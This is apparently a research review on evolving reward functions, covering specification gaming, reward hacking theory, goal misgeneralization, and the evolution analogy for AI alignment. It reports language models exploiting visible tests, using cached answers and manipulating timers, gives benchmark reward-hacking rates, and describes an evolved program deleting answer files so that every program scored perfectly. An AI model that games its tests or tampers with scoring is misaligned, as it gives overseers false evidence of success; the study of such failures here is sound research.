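$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \pi_\psi}\left[\,v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi)\,\right]$$

where J is the expected validation score, ψ stands for the proposer's weights, φ is a reward function it writes, π_ψ(φ) is the probability of writing it, and v(φ) is the validation score of the agent trained on it. The update makes high-scoring reward functions more likely. Unlike Dabney and Barto's gradient method, it doesn't have to trace how the reward changed the agent's learning, because it needs only the final score.

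DERL subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. In the first step of one run, four reward functions scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and the other four scored close to zero, so each successful one counted as about +1 and each failure as about −1. Some of the failures were not valid programs, and others penalized success. After three updates, all eight worked, and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87.

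Despite its name, this method isn't strictly evolutionary, because it changes the proposer's tendencies rather than keeping a population of reward functions and deriving new ones from them. One version, DERL-full, adds a form of selection. After each round, it copies the best agent, with everything it has learned, as the starting point for the next round. The reward function can change from round to round.

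Cheng and colleagues compared success rates in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and ScienceWorld, which has elementary-school science tasks. RLVMR uses a hand-designed reward for good reasoning steps. "New" tasks belong to categories that neither the search nor the final training included.

| | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
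| Reward for success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four primitives | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one reward function | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

The rewards that DERL found helped on new tasks, which most other searches with language models did not test. But high scores on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. In ScienceWorld, changing the reward from round to round doubled the success rate on familiar tasks, to 98.2 percent, and made almost no difference on new ones.

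In mathematics, combining rewards by hand had mixed results. Averaging the primitive rewards, some of which were for correct formatting, raised accuracy on a set of simpler problems from 82.6 to 86.5 percent but lowered it on harder ones from 58.8 to 55.8 percent. DERL's reward function raised accuracy on both sets, to 87.0 and 60.2 percent.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer matters by giving two other proposers the same number of trials on the simpler problems. Agents trained on each proposer's best reward functions reached 79.2 percent with the trained proposer, 77.2 percent with GPT-4o, and 76.5 percent with random search. GPT-4o saw the previous round's scores but was not trained on them, and the average quality of its proposals did not improve over seven rounds.

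They also deliberately reversed the sign of the primitive for correct formatting, so that using it in the ordinary way would penalize good formatting. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which turned the penalty back into a reward. The final accuracy was 77.8 percent, better than the 75.8 percent with a reward for correct answers only, though slightly below the 78.4 percent that agents reached without the primitive. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a test with a known right answer.

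It had less success where the sign made little difference to the score. One reward function that DERL found for ALFWorld was

$$g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

Suppose an agent completes a task in six actions, of which the first, third and fourth match their labels. Its reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.25. If the last two actions had also matched, the reward would have been 0.92, so this function penalizes good steps near the end. Agents trained on it scored 0.859 in one trial and 0.898 in another. Agents trained on a function that rewards good steps throughout scored between 0.875 and 0.893. Because the method divides by the standard deviation, it amplifies such differences in score once all the candidates work. In one round, three identical copies of the second function counted as about +0.3, +0.5 and +1.1.

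Success rates don't show which of the two functions values late steps correctly, and a human judge who saw only that both agents complete their tasks couldn't tell either. Finding out would require testing the agents where the two functions favor different actions, or checking each function against outcomes of known worth, as Batali and Grundy did. Researchers using language models in these searches have so far reported how often agents succeed and which behavior people prefer, so it remains unknown how accurate their agents' valuations would be outside the tasks used to test them.

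## Three ways the agent can still end up with wrong values

A designer wants something, such as a robot that walks well, and writes a fitness function to represent it. Selection finds a reward function that produces high fitness, and an agent learns its values from that reward function. An error at any step carries over to later ones. The fitness function may measure the wrong thing, the reward function may work only in the worlds where it evolved, and the agent may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward function.

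### Exploited fitness functions

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolutionary searches surprised the people running them. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could move over land. Their fitness was their average speed over a life of ten seconds. Instead of legs, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over and picked up speed on the way down. Sims had to give each creature time to settle before he started measuring.

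Peter Krcah had a similar problem twice when he bred creatures to jump. He first measured the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached, and some creatures became tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched the creatures, he saw that they had a heavy head on top of a long pole and were tipping over head first instead of jumping, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

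Other cases come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. When the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all the others received perfect scores.

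A search over reward functions can go wrong in the same way as these searches over bodies and programs. With Sims's measure, selection would favor the reward functions that led agents to fall fastest, and the agents would learn to value falling. Their valuations would match the fitness function, so the reinforcement correlation would be high despite the mistake. Evolving the reward function would then only have moved the misspecification from the reward to the fitness function.

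### Goodhart's law

Lehman and colleagues connect these cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Designers choose a measure because it correlates with quality among ordinary candidates. Among creatures that walk, for example, the faster ones usually walk better. But a search looks for the highest scores, and those may come from candidates that move fast without walking well.

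A more thorough search is more likely to find candidates that exploit a flaw in the fitness function. Suppose one random candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw and outscores every candidate that doesn't. A search that tries 100 random candidates has about a 1 percent chance of finding such an exploit, while one that tries 50,000 has a chance of over 99 percent. An evolutionary search may need far fewer candidates, because it also copies and improves those that exploit the flaw only partly.

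This suggests stopping the optimization before it goes too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for stopping an agent's training before the true reward starts to fall. The rule worked in every case, but it stopped training so early that it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the flawed reward was close to the true one.

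### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent can optimize a substitute reward, or proxy, without any risk to the true one. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect, and J₂(π) its total proxy reward. They call the two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

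$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward function is hackable if an agent can gain proxy reward but lose true reward by switching from one policy, π′, to another, π. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward never decreases the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it sometimes scores two plans equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

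Even this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 per day on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten averages 0.9. But the owner gets 1 per day from the first robot and an average of 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's total reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward function. When two reward functions rank policies differently, a policy that can randomize freely can make some small shift in these frequencies that raises one total and lowers the other. Therefore, if the set of possible policies includes every small variation on at least one policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same total.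 The result still holds when the set is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

The result is more hopeful when the agent has a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this by requiring that the frequencies of states and actions under these policies not all lie on one line. But a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which proxy is unhackable.

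These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A fitness function that gives a humanoid zero if it falls at any time in its life may not have this form. Skalse and colleagues also say their definition is arguably too strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a reward function hackable even if no learner would ever find those policies. Hackable reward functions do not always lead to hacking. In one set of experiments they cite, optimizing a deliberately flawed reward caused hacking in five of nine settings.

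Another reason this standard is too demanding for an evolved reward function is that wrong rankings matter only if the agent that will use the function can find the wrongly ranked policies. The short-sighted forager's bonus for walking is hackable, because it can lead a better planner to eat less, yet it quadrupled the short-sighted agent's fitness when the grove was full.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice, and proposes a looser definition of a hackable proxy. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense. An engineer could apply the same idea to an evolved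 reward by checking whether its agent earns less true reward than one trained on the existing hand-made reward, though this still requires some way to measure true reward.

### Flawed scoring in current language models

Recent large language models also exploit flawed scores, so flawed scoring remains a problem even with learners much more capable than the agents in Lehman and colleagues' cases. The language models' developers did not train them with evolved reward functions, so we can't tell from these models how often an evolved reward would go wrong.

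The research organization METR has reported that some leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their speed, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models took such shortcuts in tasks with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took them 0 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the shortcuts more common, but the comparison covers only one model family and one test procedure.

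A rate of zero applies only to the shortcuts in that test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another, even among loopholes of the same type. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore warns against combining these rates into one figure. It recommends that researchers report whether the model could see the scoring code and whether the behavior persists after they close the loophole.

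### Several measures and human review

Using several fitness measures helps, because an exploit then has to satisfy all of them. If the tests for the sorting program had also checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, the empty list would have failed. A second measure can also reveal a problem that the first doesn't capture, such as EvoNav's robot getting in people's way.

However, measures that share a weakness fail together. If a candidate deleted the answer files that several tests rely on, all of those tests would become worthless. The designer also has to decide how to combine the measures. In a weighted sum, a very high score on one measure can make up for a poor score on another, and the weights can be wrong.

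Human review caught many of the exploits that Lehman and colleagues describe. In one search for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions, an expert rejected the best-scoring layouts as geologically absurd. But rejecting a result doesn't fix the fitness function. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

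Reviewers also judge only what they can see. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and the learned model scored this as a success. A person watching through the same camera could make the same mistake. Review also takes a lot of effort during a search, and judges like REvolve's see only short clips.

### Reward functions that fit their worlds too closely

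Even with a good fitness function, selection can produce agents that do well for the wrong reason. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that the networks could not inherit the answer. Some networks still scored highly despite having almost no connections and ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to alternate between eating and refusing. Randomizing the order of the objects solved the problem.

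Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether an evolved reward function would work outside the worlds used to select it. The agents lived in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. They received a reward for completing the task and an evolved reward for satisfying four needs: to see something new, pick up an object, drop one, and open or close a door or open a box. Each need h_k starts at 0.5, falls when its event occurs, and may grow back. The evolved reward at each step is the drop in a weighted sum V:

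$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k\,h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

The genome has 12 numbers, which set the weight w_k of each need, how much one event relieves the need, and how fast the need returns. In the winning reward function, the weight for picking things up was 0.632, and one pickup satisfied that need for the rest of the episode. The first pickup therefore earned 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16, and later ones earned nothing.

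Metoyer tested 120 reward functions on two tasks using CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each generation of candidates from a probability distribution and then adjusts the distribution toward the best ones. He tested another 120 using random search. He then trained 20 new agents with the best reward function from each search, on both tasks and on a third, KeyCorridor, that neither search had used. The table gives success rates averaged over all of training.

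| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey (in search) | UnlockPickup (in search) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both reward functions from the searches helped on the new task, KeyCorridor. The CMA-ES reward had no statistically significant advantage over the other on the two tasks used for selection, but it had a clear advantage on KeyCorridor. Reward functions that are hard to distinguish on the selection tasks can perform very differently on other tasks.

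The hand-designed reward did best on KeyCorridor, where Metoyer's set-up gave it extra information. It rewarded only exploration, picking up keys, and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES reward rewarded the first door or box of any kind. KeyCorridor has several doors, so agents may have used up this reward before they reached the locked one. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

Metoyer then gave new agents an extra action that reset all four needs to zero without penalty. On DoorKey, the average success rate with the CMA-ES reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents with no added reward. The reset raised the average reward from needs only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. But after using it, an agent gained almost no further reward from picking up a key or opening a door, so the evolved reward probably stopped guiding agents through the task. Late in training,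 agents used the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, fewer than the 14.3 percent expected from random choice, so they weren't fixated on it. Many of their other choices were still close to random.

### What held-out environments can and cannot detect

Researchers can detect some of these problems by testing reward functions in environments not used in the search. Training new agents in the same environments is enough to reveal lucky scores. In Metoyer's search, all three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three from random search, but the order reversed completely when he trained ten new agents per task with each reward function. Luck doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the random-search finalists' scores rose.

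Testing a reward function on new tasks shows whether it depends on details of the old ones, and some learned rewards do well. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) searched in a single grid world for programs that reward curiosity. The best ones matched or beat published methods in four very different environments. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and after changes in how the environment responded to actions. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) also succeeded on unseen tasks, but notes that its method needs training tasks that share structure with the test tasks.

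A held-out test cannot reveal errors in situations that are missing from it as well. Metoyer's reward function worked on a new task, KeyCorridor, but that environment had no reset button, so the test could not show what a reset would do. If designers keep choosing reward functions by their scores on a held-out environment, it becomes part of selection and is no longer an independent test.

Populations can also adapt to the test used to select them. Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria tried to keep digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved not to replicate when they received the test environment's inputs, but they continued to replicate faster outside it. When Ofria made the inputs the same in both places, the organisms began to sometimes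 skip the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

Evolution may also select agents in a simulator that differs from the world where they are used. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The software applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this problem formally, calling a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. This is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee a safe alternative, although it does for reward functions. The paper also gives a limited planning horizon within which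 any such error stays small.

### Varying the worlds and inspecting the reward

Metoyer recommends selecting reward functions across tasks with different structures, and including any exploits the designer can anticipate. A search that had included a reset button could have selected against functions that reward pressing it. But each additional task requires another training run for every candidate reward function, and designers can't include exploits they haven't thought of.

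Another remedy is to read the evolved reward function before using it. Metoyer calculated from the 12 numbers that a reset at the start of an episode would give a reward of 0.64, the most the needs could ever give, and predicted before the test that learning would collapse. This is good evidence for inspection, but inspection was easy here because the reward function was small and he already had a particular exploit in mind. It would be harder with the formula evolved for PixelCopter, and harder still with a neural network.

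Inspecting a reward function can also mislead us about which parts of it are useful. Across all 240 candidates, those with a positive weight for dropping objects had higher average fitness than the rest, 0.296 against 0.201. Among only the randomly drawn candidates, those with a positive weight had lower average fitness, 0.105 against 0.171. The positive weight may have become common because CMA-ES kept sampling near the fittest early candidates, which happened to have it.

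### When a correct reward teaches the wrong goal

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, separates two problems that can produce similar behavior. In *outer misalignment*, the reward function rewards something the programmer didn't want, as in CoastRunners. In *inner misalignment*, also called *goal misgeneralization*, the reward function may be right, but what the agent has learned doesn't match it in new situations. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans by its learned value function, since the reward arrives only after it acts. The reward can then correct the value function for future decisions, but some actions can't be undone.

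Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and skillfully made its way to the end of the level.

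The agent's score partly hides this mistake. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent did not seek out the coin and would run right past it, but it still got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and the learned value function had learned different wrong goals. The value function gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin, with no discernible difference between the two cases. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the values were highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases. Someone inspecting the value function would therefore have seen that the agent had learned the wrong goal, but could not have predicted what it would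 do.

Two checks help distinguish a bad reward function from bad learning. One is to see how much reward the agent earns while doing the wrong thing. If the reward function is at fault, the agent often earns a lot, as in CoastRunners. In CoinRun, the reward function was right, so the agent earned little in the new levels. The other check is to train a new agent in the new environment with the same reward function. New CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin when its position varied. Metoyer's new agents still failed in the world with the reset button, so the fault lay in his reward function rather than in an old habit.

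### Why reward need not become the agent's aim

CoinRun supports the more general argument that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. A learning rule such as Q-learning uses reward to change the agent's estimates, but it doesn't require the agent to want reward or even to represent it. Each coin strengthened whatever tendencies had led the agent to it, which in every training level included moving right.

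Byrnes illustrates this with people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they have learned to value other things and don't want to become addicted, so they never have the experience that would change their values. Some take medication that makes a drug less rewarding. This is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer would find it hard to correct an agent that avoided or edited its rewards in this way.

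The argument is weaker for agents that explore widely and train for a long time. Q-learning's estimates converge on the values its reward function implies if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Training that often includes situations where the learned goal and the reward differ, even slightly, keeps pushing the agent toward the reward. Some agents might also come to pursue reward itself, because nothing predicts reward better. It is hard to predict which of these aims a particular agent will learn.

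More training is not always better, either. Byrnes describes a dilemma in which too little training leaves an agent with whatever motivations its early experience happened to produce, while too much fits its motivations so closely to the reward function that it exploits the function's errors. He expects stopping the learning after a set time would be too crude a solution. For an agent with an evolved reward function, the right amount of training would depend on how accurate that function is outside the worlds where it evolved.

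### Training on situations that separate the goals

Varying the training worlds reduces goal misgeneralization if it separates the right goal from the wrong one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

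Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can end with any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, it may end with this one. In two of their three simulated worlds, ordinary training went wrong unless about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the mistaken one, while in the third, 1 percent was enough.

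One proposed remedy is to train more often on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so training concentrates on those mazes. In theory, a policy that comes close to minimizing its worst regret cannot lose much score by pursuing the wrong goal in any of the available levels. In the experiments, the best version of the method kept agents from pursuing the wrong goal in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 required different behavior for the right and wrong goals.

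That version calculated the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible outside small simulations. When it used estimated scores instead, the method did worse than ordinary training in a world with keys and chests. It also needs a way to find or create levels that tell the goals apart.

It also assumes that the reward is reliable in those levels. An evolved reward function is likely to be least reliable there, because selection can't remove errors that matter in so few worlds.

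## Animals and humans as the natural case

Natural selection and animal learning form the same outer and inner loops, and have run for more than 500 million years without a designer. Researchers can observe this process, but they can't repeat it with one condition changed or read an animal's reward function as Metoyer read his 12 numbers. They infer what an animal finds rewarding from what it seeks and avoids, especially when it is too young to have learned much.

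### Inherited tastes and the rules that correct them

Rats eat nearly everything, so they are always at risk of poisoning themselves. Al-Shawaf, in *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy* (2025), describes how their innate tastes help them cope. Rats innately like sweet foods, which tend to provide energy, and dislike bitter ones, which tend to contain poisonous alkaloids. These valuations are usually right, but some bitter foods are safe and some sweet ones are dangerous.

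*BitterSweet* gives a rough idea of how loosely bitterness matches toxicity, using a model that predicts taste from chemical structure. The model predicted a bitter taste for 55 percent of about 580,000 compounds in a database of toxic substances, and for 38 percent of about 20,000 compounds found in food. It predicted a sweet taste for 26 percent of the toxic compounds. Predicted bitterness is only about one and a half times as common among the toxic compounds as among the food compounds. These percentages count a rare industrial chemical the same as a poison that rats met every day, so they don't measure how well bitterness matched toxicity in the conditions where rats evolved. Still, a rat that relied on taste alone would probably refuse a lot of good food and swallow some poison.

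According to Al-Shawaf, rats follow four rules that make up for much of this:

- They prefer familiar foods to new ones.
- They eat only a little of a new food the first time, so a poison is more likely to make them ill than to kill them.
- They don't eat two new foods in the same meal.
- They wait a long time between meals, which gives an illness time to appear before they eat anything else.

The last two rules let a rat work out which food made it ill, but Kanagawa and Doya's agents had no such rules to help them identify poison.

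*The Insula and Taste Learning* reports that rodents learn to avoid water sweetened with saccharin after a single pairing with a drug that makes them feel sick. A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would have moved its estimate only a tenth of the way toward the new value. The rodents' learned aversion overrides their inherited liking for sweetness. Experience can also weaken an inherited dislike. In *Taste aversion learning during successive negative contrast*, rats at first avoided bitter quinine, but their aversion shrank as they kept drinking it without harm.

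These learning rules can also lead a rat to the wrong conclusion. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes how the researcher Rzóska fed rats poisoned bait. The survivors avoided that bait afterward, but when he put the same poison in a different food, they readily ate it. They had apparently blamed the food for the illness, which is a good guess when the poison is part of a plant but not when a person can mix it into any food.

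Selection seems to have shaped when rats learn as well as what they like. *Evolution and Development of Dual Ingestion Systems in Mammals* reports experiments in which researchers pumped flavored milk into the mouths of rat pups and then made them ill. After one trial, the pups avoided food with that flavor. But pups that were attached to their mother's nipple when they got the same milk showed no sign of aversion. A pup that learned to refuse its mother's milk would starve, so this exception probably raises fitness. It also makes rats hard to compare with the simulated agents in most of these studies, whose learning rule stayed fixed while only the reward function evolved. Good feeding behavior in a rat is evidence that its rewards and learning rules work well together, but weaker evidence that the rewards alone are accurate.

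Animals cannot sense some quantities that matter for fitness, such as relatedness, so they respond to a substitute. Belding's ground squirrels are less aggressive toward squirrels they grew up with, whether or not they are related. Nestmates are usually siblings, so the substitute normally works, but it fails for a squirrel raised among unrelated squirrels. The squirrels can also recognize sisters by smell, even ones they have never met, which gives them a second, independent cue.

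An animal cannot learn to avoid a danger that kills it at the first encounter. Kittens and chicks raised in the dark try to escape the first time something looms toward them. Natural selection has to produce such a response directly, and can do so only if the danger is common enough to affect fitness.

### Old rewards in new surroundings

Humans inherited a liking for sweetness too. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes it as an adaptation to a time when people lived near starvation on foods such as apples and roast rabbit. People still have it now that chocolate is cheap. The reward function hasn't changed, but the foods that earn the most reward have. The rats' rules offer little protection here, because they depend on illness soon after the meal, and the harm from too much sugar takes years to appear.

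The dislike of bitterness has a similar problem. *Bitter taste receptors* notes that cabbage and Brussels sprouts contain nutrients that most diets lack. Even children tolerate the plants' defensive chemicals well, but one of these chemicals is so bitter that many people refuse the vegetables. *Bitter Taste Perception in BaYaka Hunter-Gatherers* points out that other bitter substances are harmless in small doses, like the caffeine in coffee, or useful as medicine, like a compound in willow bark. People learn to enjoy coffee and tonic water, so experience can correct this inherited valuation.

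Sex is pleasurable even when people use contraception to prevent pregnancy, the result that presumably made this reward useful. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that before the 20th century nobody had an explicit concept of *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts an individual's own reproduction and their effect on the reproduction of relatives. Our ancestors therefore could not have checked whether an act would raise it.

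These mismatches are too recent to show whether selection would eventually correct them. The contraceptive pill dates from 1960, less than three human generations ago. Even an inherited error that reduces an individual's fitness by a fifth would take about 500 years to become rare.

### Did selection fail with humans?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often cite contraception as a warning. Natural selection favored genetic fitness throughout human history, yet it produced minds that pursue other things. Training an AI on some standard might likewise produce an agent that doesn't value that standard. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that humans don't value only fitness. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that would better lead you to safe places with plenty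 of food. An agent that valued only fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects that your objections wouldn't be about how many descendants you might lose.

Steven Byrnes gives the example of sperm and egg donation. Donating would greatly increase a person's genetic fitness, but many people who know this still don't donate. If men cared about fitness above all, they would pay their life savings to donate sperm. Ignorance can't explain why these people don't donate, so the example is strong evidence that they care more about other things.

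People care about their children, which is close to caring about fitness. Soares replies that two goals that agree under ordinary conditions can diverge when an agent is powerful enough to pursue one to an extreme. He therefore expects a bad future from an AI whose objectives include goodness only the way human values include fitness. He presents this as a separate, more controversial claim, and it doesn't follow from the facts about humans alone.

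Jacob Cannell argues the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behavior fails to keep up. Cannell judges the outcome by how many copies of their genes humans have made, rather than by what people think about. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually led species away from reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped having children and died out, but we don't. He adds that some people, such as nobles concerned with their bloodlines, have consciously pursued something like fitness.

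The missing ruins are weak evidence for Cannell's view, because they would be equally expected if no other species ever became intelligent enough to run the risk. A commenter called TekhneMakre also objects to the score itself, because selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes, even at the expense of the species. In a population of 1,000, for example, a gene might give its carriers 1 percent more offspring while each copy lowers everyone's offspring by 0.002 percent. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. Once all 1,000 have it, each has about 1 percent fewer offspring than before the gene appeared. By the standard of relative gene frequency, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing, however many humans there are. Cannell responds that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are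 a success by any reasonable measure.

Soares is mostly asking whether humans value fitness, while Cannell is mostly asking how much fitness they have achieved. The answers can differ, since some of Batali and Grundy's agents scored well with badly distorted values. Soares and Cannell actually disagree about whether a high score will last once agents have many more options. Humans are a single example, and so far the outcome is unknown.

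Byrnes thinks that an agent trained by an algorithm that rewards X *need not* desire X, and that human evolution illustrates this. Cannell disputes the example, arguing that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his descendants wanted fitness in every sense available to him. Byrnes's claim is easy to confuse with the much stronger one that the agent *cannot* desire X. He rejects the stronger claim because, among billions of people, there is almost certainly someone who knows what inclusive fitness is and wants to maximize it. Without knowing the learning algorithm, Byrnes won't estimate how likely an agent is to fail badly at X when nobody takes special care, and he doesn't think evolution resembles AI training closely enough to provide an estimate.

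He also points out that the historical record fits many different fitness functions. Selection for copies of DNA molecules and selection for copies of the same information in any form would have produced the same history. If people one day moved their minds into computers, they would score zero by the first standard and possibly very well by the second. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that copying the genome a few extra times in every cell would take few resources and multiply an animal's DNA, yet lower its fitness, because fitness depends on how far a trait spreads and not on the number of molecules that encode it.

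Kaj Sotala goes further and argues that selection never had fitness as its target. For example, a breeder who has 100 moths and wants light ones might breed all 36 light moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. The gene for lightness would then rise from 60 to 67.5 percent, but its fitness would only measure how strongly the breeder favored lightness. In nature, the favored trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones did better again when the air became cleaner. On this view, we should expect humans to pursue the things that selection favored in them, such as sex, having children and caring for them, and they mostly do. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, for example through infanticide, and foragers have had smaller families than farmers.

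Sotala concludes that an AI trained on one constant standard should stick to it more reliably than humans have stuck to fitness. Batali and Grundy's simulations give some reason to doubt this, since their fitness function never changed and the agents still evolved false values.

### What a designer can do differently

The comparison between evolution and a designed search has several limits:

| | Biological evolution | A search run by a designer |
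|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Reproductive success, which favors different traits as conditions change | The designer chooses the measure and can correct it |
| Reward function | Nobody inspects it | The designer can read it, if it is simple enough, and test it |
| Worlds | Only those that happen to occur | The designer can add rare or future situations |
| Time | Over 500 million years and quadrillions of animals | Often a few hundred or thousand candidates |
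| Intention | None | Someone can notice a problem and stop |

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for this reason. If careful people bred humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, he would expect the results to be friendly and correctable, at least within the current range of human behavior. This is more encouraging than the contraception example, but it assumes that the breeders can recognize friendliness. Krcah couldn't tell from his creatures' scores that they were toppling over instead of jumping.

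Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the sudden growth of human abilities had causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes remain. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, they could use an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost. *A lens on the sharp left turn* explains that, in his view, current AI training resembles one continuous lifetime, so there is no similar supply of lost learning to recover.

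Pope's objection is weaker for evolved reward functions than for ordinary AI training. Like biological evolution, the basic method discards what each generation has learned. This makes it much closer to evolution than the training of a language model is, so the example of animals and humans is more relevant to it.

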